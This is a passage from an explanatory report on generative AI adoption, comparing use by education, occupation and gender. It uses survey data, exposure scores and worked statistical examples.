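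The role of reading and writing is the least studied. People who read and write a great deal may find it easier to put a request into words, and may have more text they want help with. Testing this would require comparing people with the same qualification and similar jobs by their reading scores, or by how much they read and write in their own time. Neither the Korean regression nor the breakdowns by qualification above include such a measure. Among Americans, 34% of those with a bachelor's degree and 39% of those with a postgraduate degree have used ChatGPT for learning, compared with 26% of all adults. This fits the explanation, as does the large Korean estimate for doctorates, but people with doctorates often do research, which may suit LLMs for other reasons.

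Bick and colleagues found that early adoption of generative AI at work closely resembles early adoption of the personal computer, by education and occupation, which suggests that the education gap may have little to do with language. Both patterns could arise if graduates generally take up new office technology first. Personality could also explain them. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 people on Prolific and found that those who learned with LLMs were younger and more educated than those who did not. Their main motives were curiosity and openness to new technology. Curious people may also stay in education longer, in which case a degree would predict use without causing it.

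### Larger gains for the less skilled, wider use among the educated

Several early studies suggested that AI would help the least skilled most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. According to Imas, productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30 to 35% among the less experienced agents, while the top fifth barely became faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Noy and Zhang also found larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers in a 2023 writing experiment. Yet surveys show that better-educated people use AI more.

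Both findings can be true because the early studies measured the gain from using AI, while the surveys measure how many people use it. Suppose that 20% of workers without a degree use AI and each becomes 30% more productive, while 50% of workers with postgraduate degrees use it and each becomes 15% more productive. Averaged over everyone in each group, including non-users, productivity rises by 6% for workers without a degree and 7.5% for the postgraduates, even though the less educated users each gain twice as much.

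Much of the conflict also comes from the word "skill", which in these studies meant experience or past performance within one job. A new support agent with a degree may therefore count as less skilled than a veteran without one. The Danish study that Imas cites found that each additional year of experience made workers 0.6 percentage points less likely to adopt ChatGPT. The early studies suggest that less experienced workers, who were more likely to use the tool, would also gain more from it.

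Imas adds that experiments remove many of the obstacles to adoption. Participants received a task that suited the AI, and often instruction or a tool built into their work. Most workplaces provide less help. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to whether firms actively encourage workers to use AI. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with their work, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. The less educated group may be underestimating AI, or may be right that it can do little for their jobs.

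In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners access to an AI mentor through WhatsApp and let them ask whatever they liked. The average effect on their businesses was zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well raised their revenue by over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The AI gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where the advice was less useful.

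Studies newer than the support-agent study (first version 2023, journal publication 2025) give less support to the idea that the least skilled gain most. Chen and Stratton (2026), summarised by Imas, followed about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms. Coding activity rose by 8.5%. The effects were slightly larger for senior engineers than for junior ones, but the difference could be due to chance. An internal Google study in 2024 also found larger effects for more experienced developers, who may be better at checking AI-generated code.

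Suh and Oh's 2025 survey does support the claim that less experienced workers gain more. Users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, and those with ten years less experience saved about 1 percentage point more. Schooling made no clear difference to the time saved, but four-year graduates reported an increase in output about 3 points larger than that of people who had finished only high school. Workers estimated both their time savings and their change in output themselves, and the regression explains less than 5% of the variation in time saved. Still, these results give no sign that less educated workers gain more, a pattern that would conflict with the adoption figures.

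Beginners may also learn less when they rely on AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who left most of the work to the assistant scored below 40% on a later test, while those who asked it for explanations and checked the results learned about as much as developers without AI. The assistant didn't make developers faster on average.

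### Students and fields of study

*AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (Marken, 2026) found that 57% of American college students used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. Students on two-year associate degrees used it about as much as those on bachelor's degrees. Among American adults overall, however, people with only some college use AI much less than graduates do. This difference may arise after college, when the two groups enter different jobs, but today's students are also younger than most graduates and started college when chatbots already existed.

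Business, technology and engineering students use AI most. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics are also overrepresented in the Anthropic data on Claude's student users that Imas cites. Claude's popularity among programmers could exaggerate that pattern, but the college survey did not depend on which chatbot students used. Male students were more likely than female students to use AI daily (27% against 17%). Because men outnumber women in engineering and technology, the differences by gender and by field probably overlap.

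### Has the education gap narrowed?

NORC asked people in the United States the same questions three times in 2025. Use rose at every level of education, but the gap between levels did not narrow.

| AI use, at least occasionally | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal life: high school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Personal life: bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |
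| Gap in points | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| At work: high school or less | 27% | 43% | 38% |
| At work: bachelor's degree or more | 58% | 63% | 74% |
| Gap in points | 31 | 20 | 36 |

Both gaps had shrunk by August, but by November they were wider than before. Each poll had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents. If about 400 people were in each education group, chance alone could move the gap in personal use by about 9 points between two polls, so these figures don't prove that that gap widened.

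A larger Pew Research Center survey also points to a wider gap at work. The share of workers who did some of their work with AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 among those with at least a bachelor's degree, and from 13% to 16% among those with less education (The Spokesman-Review, 2025). The gap grew by either measure, from 7 to 12 points and from an odds ratio of about 1.7 to 2.0. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that weekly LLM use among American adults rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026, with growth in all demographic groups. That growth doesn't show whether the education gap changed. In Britain the gap was still 27 points in the winter of 2025–26, according to DSIT.

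Among Americans, the gender gap is now mostly in daily use, while the education gap in personal use is mostly in whether people use AI at all. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that daily personal use was similar at every level of education in August 2025, but graduates were the least likely to avoid AI altogether. Users with less schooling therefore seem to use AI at least as often as users with a degree. If 19% of each group used it daily, as in the whole sample, then about 37% of users with a high school education or less were daily users, compared with 28% of users with a degree.

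The gap between graduates and non-graduates in whether they use AI at all could shrink, because 78% of graduates already use it in their personal lives and that share can't rise much further. Younger people without degrees will also have more experience with AI, since more than half of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (2026). Among adults, the change may be slow. About seven in ten Americans who didn't use chatbots in February 2026 told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely.

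## Occupation and use

In the Real-Time Population Survey, 87% of computer and information research scientists use generative AI for their work, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. Use therefore varies far more by occupation than by gender or education, at least at the extremes. Researchers have studied these differences by estimating what an LLM could do in each occupation and by asking workers what they use it for. The results of the two methods match only partly, and neither method explains why use varies so much among people in the same job.

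### How researchers score exposure

Many exposure scores use a method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They started from O\*NET, an American government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work, meaning that the person who receives it would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could meet this standard. Other tasks count as exposed only with added software, which someone would first have to build on top of the LLM.

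An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed, 4 need added software and 10 are not exposed. Eloundou and her co-authors calculate three scores, which differ in how much weight they give the 4 tasks that need added software.

| Score | Weight of tasks that need added software | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
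| α (alpha) | None | 6 ÷ 20 | 0.30 |
| β (beta) | Half | (6 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 20 | 0.40 |
| ζ (zeta) | Full | (6 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.50 |

The researchers' main score is β, which averages 0.30 across occupations when people do the rating. They also give double weight to tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation. If the 10 exposed tasks were core and the other 10 supplementary, β would rise to 16/30, or 0.53. If it were the other way round, β would fall to 8/30, or 0.27.

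The β score does not account for how long each task takes, so a β of 0.40 does not mean that an LLM would save workers 40% of their time. It also does not mean that 40% of workers use one. The score depends heavily on how much weight is given to the raters' guesses about future software. Only 3% of American workers are in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed on α, compared with 19% on β and 49% on ζ.

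The raters were the researchers, contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. None of them needed firsthand knowledge of the occupations. The contractors mostly did not know which occupation an activity came from, so a single rating for "execute sales or other financial transactions" had to cover both a casino cashier and an online merchant. GPT-4 and the human raters put a task in the same class about two-thirds of the time, although their average ratings for whole occupations agreed more closely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) objects that such scores are a black box. For example, a rating of a host's task of recording restaurant reservations does not show which steps an LLM could do.

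### Exposure compared with measured use

Bick and colleagues measured use directly by surveying nearly 14,000 American workers in four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. Respondents typed in their job title, which the survey software matched to a standard occupation. They then saw the ten most important O\*NET tasks for that occupation and ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work also ticked the tasks it regularly helped them with.

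The researchers built two indexes from these answers. The occupation index is the share of workers in an occupation who use generative AI for their job. The task index is the share of people doing a task who use generative AI for that task. A manager who uses ChatGPT only to draft marketing plans counts as a user in the occupation index, but counts as a user in the task index only for that task.

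More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using generative AI, but only 40% have at least half. These percentages weight each occupation by its number of workers, so roughly 80% of American workers are in the first group and 40% are in the second. Adoption is lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

The share of workers in an occupation who use AI can be higher than the share who use it for any single task, because different workers use it for different tasks. If everyone in an occupation did five tasks and had an independent 30% chance of using AI for each, 83% would use it for at least one.

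The researchers tested how well exposure predicts use by comparing their indexes with three scores from Eloundou and her co-authors and three older scores. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated how suitable occupations were for machine learning in general. Webb (2020) compared job tasks with the text of patents, and Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities an occupation requires with the abilities AI systems had shown.

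| Exposure score | Variation in use explained, across occupations | Variation in use explained, across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | under 1% | not available |
| α | 5% | 7% |
| Webb | 23% | not available |
| β | 40% | 34% |
| ζ | 50% | 44% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | not available |

The best scores explain about half of the differences in use between occupations. A score would explain 100% if use rose exactly in step with it. The paper's range of 5% to 53% leaves out the oldest score. α, which counts only what ChatGPT could do alone in early 2023, explains very little, perhaps because today's models and software can do much of what the raters then thought would need extra tools.

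These results are based on the scores as first published, which GPT-4 assigned. Bick and his co-authors cite a replication in which newer models gave notably different scores, so the ranking in the table could change.

### Occupations with high and low use

Use is highest in computing, management and the professions. Around 80% of computer programmers, public relations specialists and personal financial advisers use generative AI for work. Use is lowest in jobs that are mostly physical or face to face, such as janitors (14%), fast-food workers (11%) and licensed practical nurses (10%). No respondent used it for driving trucks or collecting samples from patients.

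The next table compares use in some of these occupations with the rates Bick and colleagues predicted from ζ. It includes several of the largest overestimates and underestimates.

| Occupation | Use generative AI for work | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | 55% |
| Information security analysts | 85% | 57% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
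| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% | 31% |

Physical work can't explain why so few receptionists, tellers and medical secretaries use AI. The researchers suggest that confidential records, fixed procedures, limited computer skills and weak incentives discourage these workers from using it, and that people in jobs with more use than predicted tend to have more freedom over how they work. They did not measure any of these factors in the survey. Older software may also be part of the reason, since a receptionist with a good booking system may have little use for a chatbot. Eloundou and her co-authors noticed that their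 raters had trouble rating tasks that existing technology can automate, such as making reservations.

Some of the errors come from the prediction itself. Medical secretaries, customer service representatives, operations research analysts and insurance claims clerks all have the same predicted rate of 61%, probably because ζ has reached its maximum of 1 for all four. If no prediction can exceed 61%, the method will underestimate use among programmers and security analysts. Chance also contributes to the errors, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With a sample of 20, a true rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 28% to 72%. The most surprising results, such as the one for construction equipment operators, are the most likely to be partly due to a small sample.

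The share of employed Americans who use generative AI at work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly figures for broad groups of occupations.

| Occupation group | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
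| Management | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| Business and financial operations | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| Personal care and service | 15% | 37% | 21% |

Managers' use rose by 22 percentage points in a year. More than half of that rise came in the third quarter of 2025, when the researchers added the task questions, so the new questionnaire could have caused some of it. Bick and colleagues found a similar jump that quarter in business and financial operations, followed by slower growth.

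The gap between managers and personal care workers appears to have grown from 35 to 51 points. But it was only 28 points in the first quarter of 2026, because Bick and colleagues' estimate for personal care workers jumped to 37% before falling back. A real change that large and fast is unlikely. Averages over several quarters are more reliable for small groups, so the detailed occupation rates above combine four waves.

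### Why chat logs give a different picture

Programmers use AI more than other workers, but chat logs exaggerate the difference. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment, but Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that they account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% of those from businesses. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. Part of the gap depends on who chooses the product, how many chats each task takes, and how the company's software sorts the conversations.

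Which occupations appear to use LLMs most depends heavily on the product studied. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applies a similar method to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Among the occupations where LLM use is common, the arts carry the most weight in WildChat, while computing carries the most in the Claude logs. A single product's users can also change. The computing share of consumer Claude conversations rose from 28% to 36% and then fell to 32%, during a period when Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking based on these logs.

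Logs also count conversations rather than people. Bick and his co-authors express a task's share of all chats as proportional to

ω × *a* × *n*,

where ω is the task's share of all work, *a* is the share of workers doing it who use AI, and *n* is the number of chats needed each time. Suppose that out of 1,000 workers, 20 write code and 200 write reports. Half of the coders use AI and have 20 chats a week each, which makes 200 chats. A quarter of the report writers use it and have 2 chats each, which makes 100. Coding then accounts for two-thirds of the chats, although report writers who use AI outnumber coders who do by 50 to 10.

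Classifiers also sort chats without data on the user's job, so a large share of chats end up in vague categories such as editing. The ten largest of 332 task categories account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 22% in the worker survey.

The logs and the survey hardly agree on which tasks people use AI for. The correlation with the survey is 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Merging the 332 categories into nine broad ones raises the correlation to nearly 0.6 for ChatGPT and Claude, which means many of the errors are confusions between similar tasks. Copilot's correlation rises only to 0.20.

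Yin and Ogut show that misclassification can't be the whole problem. Anthropic uses the same classifier for its consumer and business conversations, but Yin and Ogut got opposite results when they used each set to estimate how AI exposure had affected employment. They found a negative effect with the consumer conversations and a positive one with the business conversations, though the positive one could be due to chance. They attribute the reversal to differences in the users' occupations.

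They correct for this by weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of the chats. This changes the most exposed occupations from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The new weights give a better estimate of exposure in the workforce, but they don't measure use. Only 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI for work, well below the average for all workers. The logs contain few chats from such workers and can't show whether they use another product or no AI at all.

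### What turns exposure into use in Europe

*From Exposure to Adoption* uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which consisted of face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 35 countries in 2024. Interviewers asked whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and four similar tools as examples. Twelve per cent said yes, and national figures ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Most interviews took place in the first half of that year, so the study is now useful for its comparisons between workers rather than for its levels of use, which are out of date.

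Its exposure score is calculated differently from the one in the worked example above. LLMs applied Eloundou and her co-authors' rules to tasks from an international survey of adult skills. An occupation's score is the share of its jobs that fall in the most exposed fifth of all jobs. Only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

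Some of that difference arises because exposed occupations employ more educated people in more computerised workplaces. Use is 10.1 points higher for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical step between occupations) when only age, sex, country and foreign birth are held constant. Also holding education, seniority and computer use constant reduces this to 6.6 points, and adding employment status, workplace size and industry reduces it to 4.9, about half the original figure.

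The study then compares employees within the same broad occupation to find out whose use rises most with exposure. For each characteristic, the table shows how many more percentage points a typical step in exposure adds to use among employees with it than among those without it. For example, if a step added 5 points for employees without a degree, it would add 8.8 for those with one.

| Characteristic | Considered separately | All considered together |
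|---|---|---|
| Degree or other tertiary education | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Training in the past year | 4.0 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| More abstract work, such as solving problems | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| More say in workplace decisions | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| More control over one's own tasks | 1.7 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Workplace with over 100 people | 2.4 | 1.2 (not significant) |

This list includes two kinds of autonomy. Workers with control over their own tasks can choose the order, method and speed, while those with a say in workplace decisions can influence goals and working methods. Only a say in workplace decisions still predicts AI use when all the characteristics are considered together. This gives some support to the idea that freedom at work encourages AI use, but workers with one kind of autonomy often have the other, so the data can't cleanly separate the two.

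When all the factors are considered together, the estimate for training is 2.7 points, the same as for a degree, but it is less precise, with a 95% range from about 0 to 5.4. Training may therefore matter as much as a degree or hardly at all. The question covered training of any kind, not just courses on AI.

Workplace technology explains most of the differences between countries. Exposure predicted use much more strongly where more people spent nearly all their working time at a computer (a correlation of 0.88). In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Among countries with similar levels of computer use, exposure predicted use more strongly where training was more common and jobs were more abstract, but national output per worker made no difference. With only 35 countries, these correlations can't show that more training would raise AI use. An effect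 of computer use is more plausible, because workers who rarely use a computer have few chances to use a chatbot.

### Employers' encouragement, tools and training

The European survey did not ask whether employers allow or encourage AI. Bick and colleagues asked about this in a separate project, which surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with roughly 5,000 respondents per country in 2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs. Access to AI tools and encouragement to use them both strongly predicted use, but formal AI training did not.

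Well-managed firms also have more AI users, apparently mainly because they encourage AI use and pay for the tools. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) measures management quality with an index based on workers' answers about whether their employer rewards performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation in this index is associated with 9.6 points more AI use, but the index adds little once encouragement and tools are taken into account.

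Employers' encouragement also accounts for much of the gap between the United States and Europe. Differences in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size explain about 55% of the gap on average, and adding encouragement raises that share above 95% in five of the six European countries.

These figures probably overstate the effect of encouragement. An employer may start to promote AI because the staff already use it, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice or remember a manager's endorsement. A trial that encouraged a random half of a firm's teams would measure the effect more reliably. Supplying a tool isn't enough to get people to use it, as the slow uptake of coding assistants among software engineers shows.

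The weak result for AI training does not necessarily contradict the European finding that exposure was more strongly linked to use among trained employees, because the European study measured training in general. General training is more common in jobs and firms where people keep learning, while an employer may send staff on an AI course because few of them use AI. Until someone tests AI courses in a trial, the surveys offer more support for providing tools and permission than for providing courses. Permission may matter most in the clerical jobs where use falls furthest below the predicted level. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites Danish evidence that employers' restrictions are a leading barrier among non-users.

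### Differences among people who do the same work

A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether that person uses generative AI for work. The best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%, or about half of the variation between occupations.

Because use is a yes-or-no outcome, the share of variation explained makes job title look like a weaker predictor than it is. If half of all workers were in occupations where 70% used AI, and half in occupations where 20% did, occupation would still explain only 25% of the variation. The share of correct guesses is a clearer measure. Based on the published distribution of occupation rates, a guess that no American worker uses generative AI for work would be correct for about 56% of workers. A guess that workers use it only in occupations where more than half do would be correct for about 69%. Job title therefore predicts the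 average rate among programmers or janitors well, but is only a mediocre predictor of whether a particular worker uses AI.

More detail about people's work does not help much in predicting whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would use it for a particular task.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11% |
| The task, plus age, sex, race and education | 13% |
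| The task, plus the identity of the person | 44% |

The jump in the last row shows how much depends on the person rather than the task. Identity stands for everything that stays the same across a person's tasks, including skill, curiosity, beliefs about AI and the employer's rules, so the jump does not show which of these matters.

The gaps between groups can be real even though sex and education explain little of the variation between individuals. If 47.5% of men and 42.5% of women used AI at work, that 5-point gap would mean that sex explained only about 0.25% of the variation in use. A gap can matter for equality at work even if knowing a person's sex barely helps predict whether they use AI.

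Experience is one likely source of these personal differences. Among people who now use AI at work, those who already used it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. But keen people tend to start early, so this comparison alone can't show that experience leads people to use AI for more tasks.

The researchers therefore looked at workers whose other tasks are ones for which people in general often use AI. These workers have more reason to learn to use AI, whether or not they are keen on it. When this raised their AI use on the other tasks by 10 points, their use on the task in question rose by 5 to 7 points. The same method suggests that using AI at work makes people about 50 points more likely to use it outside work, with a margin of error of about 25 points. If so, some of the education gap in private use may come from graduates' use of AI at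 work.

Both results assume that workers who are keen on AI do not end up with tasks better suited to it than their colleagues do. The researchers could control only for broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation had tasks too similar for the method to work. If enthusiasts within a broad group choose the more technical jobs, the method will count some of their enthusiasm as learning.

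Experience could explain why two people with the same job title and similar tasks differ so much in their use of AI, but a job title doesn't show how much experience someone has. A researcher who knows only that someone is a computer programmer can't tell whether that person uses AI for nearly every task or is one of the 19% who don't use it for work.

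## Why men and women with similar jobs and schooling differ

Men usually report using generative AI more than women do, even when they have similar jobs and schooling. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, a gap of 6.7 percentage points remained after controls for both. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: women may have less access to the tools, know less about them, worry more about AI's harm to society, or respond more strongly to rules against using it. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, so it is a better guide to the gap in those years than to the smaller one that American surveys find now.

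### Gaps between jobs and within jobs

An overall gender gap in AI use can have two sources. Men may hold more of the jobs in which people use AI (a composition effect), or they may use AI more than women in the same job (a within-job gap).

| | Use in office jobs | Use in care jobs | Share who hold office jobs | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 65% | 25% | 60% | 49% |
| Women | 55% | 15% | 40% | 31% |

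The overall gap is 18 points. If women had the same mix of jobs as men but kept their own rate of use in each job, 39% of them would use the tool (0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 15%). The difference in jobs therefore accounts for 8 of the 18 points, and the gap between men and women in the same job accounts for the other 10.

The split is less clear when the gender gap differs between jobs. If 25% of both women and men in care jobs used the tool, the overall gap would be 12 points. Giving women the men's mix of jobs would raise their rate by 6 points, while giving men the women's mix would lower theirs by 8. Either figure could count as the composition effect, so researchers have to state which comparison they used.

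A comparison within jobs leaves out the 8 points of the gap that come from men and women holding different jobs, even if families or schools steered women towards care work. Controlling for occupation can also distort the gap within jobs. Women who enter a job dominated by men may be unusually keen on technology, which would make the gap in that job look smaller than it would be for typical men and women.

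In Europe, differences in jobs don't seem to explain any of the gap between men and women in using AI at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* puts the gap at 4.1 percentage points before adjustment (13.8% of men and 9.7% of women) and at 4.4 points with occupation and job content held constant. The gap is widest in the occupations most exposed to AI, partly because so few workers in the least exposed occupations use AI that the gap there can only be small.

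### Danish workers in ChatGPT's first year

The most detailed comparison of men and women in the same jobs comes from Denmark. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, teachers, journalists and software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. Statistics Denmark invited 100,000 workers through their official digital mailboxes, and about 18,000 completed the survey, though some later accounts give the sample as 100,000. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each person's age, work history, pay and wealth.

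About 41% of the workers had used ChatGPT for their job. The table shows how much lower women's rate was than men's in comparisons of increasingly similar workers.

| Men and women compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| In the same occupation | 15.9 |
| Also with similar age, experience, earnings and wealth | 13.8 |
| Also in the same workplace, with a similar mix of tasks | 11.8 |

About three quarters of the gap in ChatGPT use between men and women remained among coworkers who had similar tasks, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Schooling can't explain the gap, since neither years of schooling nor grades were related to ChatGPT use within these occupations.

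Men and women had almost the same opinion of what ChatGPT could do. Men thought it could halve the time needed for 38% of the tasks in their occupation, and women for 37%. But women were uncertain about these estimates for 59% of tasks, compared with 48% for men. Holding uncertainty constant reduced the gap between male and female coworkers from 11.8 to 10.4 points, so uncertainty explains at most a little of the gap.

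The researchers also asked workers why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they believed it could save a lot of time. Of these workers, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Women were more likely than men to mention training (45% of these women did), while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions and confidential data.

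Some workers say they need training to use ChatGPT, which is hard to interpret because trying it requires no technical skill. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that this reason partly reflects reluctance, and people who had already tried ChatGPT gave it less often. But 13% of workers who had used ChatGPT and thought it could halve their working time still said they needed training before using it on the job. They may have meant training in how to check its answers or in what their employer allowed.

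The survey also included an experiment in which the researchers told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs, and the change was still there two weeks later. The information had little effect on their plans to use ChatGPT and no effect on whether they used it during those two weeks. Women responded more strongly to the information than men did.

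The experiment is good evidence that underestimating the time savings was not what kept these workers from using ChatGPT, though it does not show what did. The researchers conclude that training needs, employers' restrictions or other obstacles stood in the way, but they did not remove any of these obstacles for a random group to see whether use rose. Two weeks is also a short time to change a work habit.

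All these results describe the first year after ChatGPT's release, when many employers were passive or hostile towards it. Few people had had time to learn from colleagues, and only 7% of the workers had an active paid subscription. The size of the Danish gap is therefore a poor guide to late 2026. Any explanation still has to account for the difference between men and women who are coworkers and do similar work.

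### Access

If women used AI less because they had less access to it, offering everyone the same access should close the gap. Otis and colleagues drew on two studies in Kenya that did this. One was the trial that gave small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. In the other, researchers offered 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT.

*Are Women Missing Out on AI* reports that women were still 14% less likely than men to ask the WhatsApp mentor for advice and 12% less likely to use ChatGPT when offered it. eWeek puts the ChatGPT figure at 13.1%, from a later version of the research. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

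Across the 16 surveys the researchers had pooled at the time, women were about 25% less likely than men to use AI. Comparing that figure with the Kenyan results isn't enough to show that equal access halves the gap, because most of the surveys covered other countries and other kinds of people, and Kenyan women who run a business or use Facebook already have more access to technology than many other Kenyan women. Charter, a workplace news outlet, quotes the researchers' more cautious view that equal access might shrink the gap but probably wouldn't close it.

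The WhatsApp trial doesn't settle how much access contributes to the gender gap. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* explains that the random assignment was meant to measure the effect of AI advice on revenues and profits. To measure the contribution of access, the researchers would have had to compare the gap among people who were offered the tool with the gap among similar people who had to find it themselves. Even with the same offer, the women may have had less free time than the men or less control over a shared phone.

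In richer countries, unequal access is a less likely explanation. Danish coworkers could all use the free version of ChatGPT unless their employer blocked it, yet the gap between men and women was still about 12 percentage points. Access to paid versions may differ more, because people must be able and willing to pay for them.

### Self-rated knowledge

The best-known evidence on knowledge comes from *The gen AI gender gap*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 890 American heads of household in February 2024 and asked them to rate their knowledge of generative AI from 1 to 7. They then calculated how large the gap would be between men and women who gave similar answers.

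| Held constant | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 |
| Demographics, including age, income, education and employment | 10.4 |
| Demographics, plus trust and privacy | 7.5 |
| Demographics, plus expected benefits and risks at work | 8.4 |
| Demographics, plus self-rated knowledge | 0.5 |

Adjusting for knowledge of AI alone removed almost the whole gap between men and women. Because knowledge, trust and expected benefits overlap, the researchers also divided the reduction among them using a method that doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. Knowledge accounted for about 74% of the reduction, and trust and expected benefits shared the rest about equally. The 74% refers only to the part of the gap that these three factors explain, and it doesn't mean that teaching women about AI would remove three quarters of the gap.

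The main problem is that people learn about AI by using it. If everyone who had used AI rated their knowledge at 5 and everyone else rated theirs at 2, comparing people with the same rating would remove the gender gap completely, even if knowledge had no effect on who started using AI. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that their results may not be causal.

Having tried AI can't explain the whole difference between men's and women's self-rated knowledge. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated themselves 3.40 on average and women 2.71, but the share who had used AI differed by only 13 percentage points. For that gap alone to produce the 0.69-point difference in ratings, trying AI would have to raise a person's rating by more than 5 points. Men probably also rated themselves higher because they used AI more often, knew more to begin with or were more confident.

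Studies that measure knowledge less subjectively find a weaker link between knowledge and the gender gap. In the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, experience with older language tools was the strongest positive predictor of chatbot use, but controlling for it barely changed the odds ratio for women. Either experience with older tools teaches people little about chatbots, or unfamiliarity with technology explains only a small part of the gap.

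In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) tested prompt-writing skill directly in a survey of 595 students at the Norwegian School of Economics. They showed the students a picture of an optical illusion, asked them to write a prompt that would get ChatGPT to name it, and ran each prompt 50 times. Women's prompts produced the right name 28% of the time and men's 37%. The gap in confidence was larger, as 81% of men and 60% of women were at least somewhat confident that their prompt would work.

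The women who wrote the best prompts were not the ones who used AI most. In the top fifth of students by admission grade, women's prompts succeeded 46% of the time and men's 39%. Yet fewer than 55% of women in each of the top three fifths used AI at least occasionally, compared with 75% to 87% of men. In the bottom fifth, women used AI about as much as men did, but the women's prompts succeeded only 17% of the time. These groups are small, because only 145 women reported their grades, and the test also depended on recognising the illusion. Still, the results don't suggest that a lack of skill kept the most able women from using AI.

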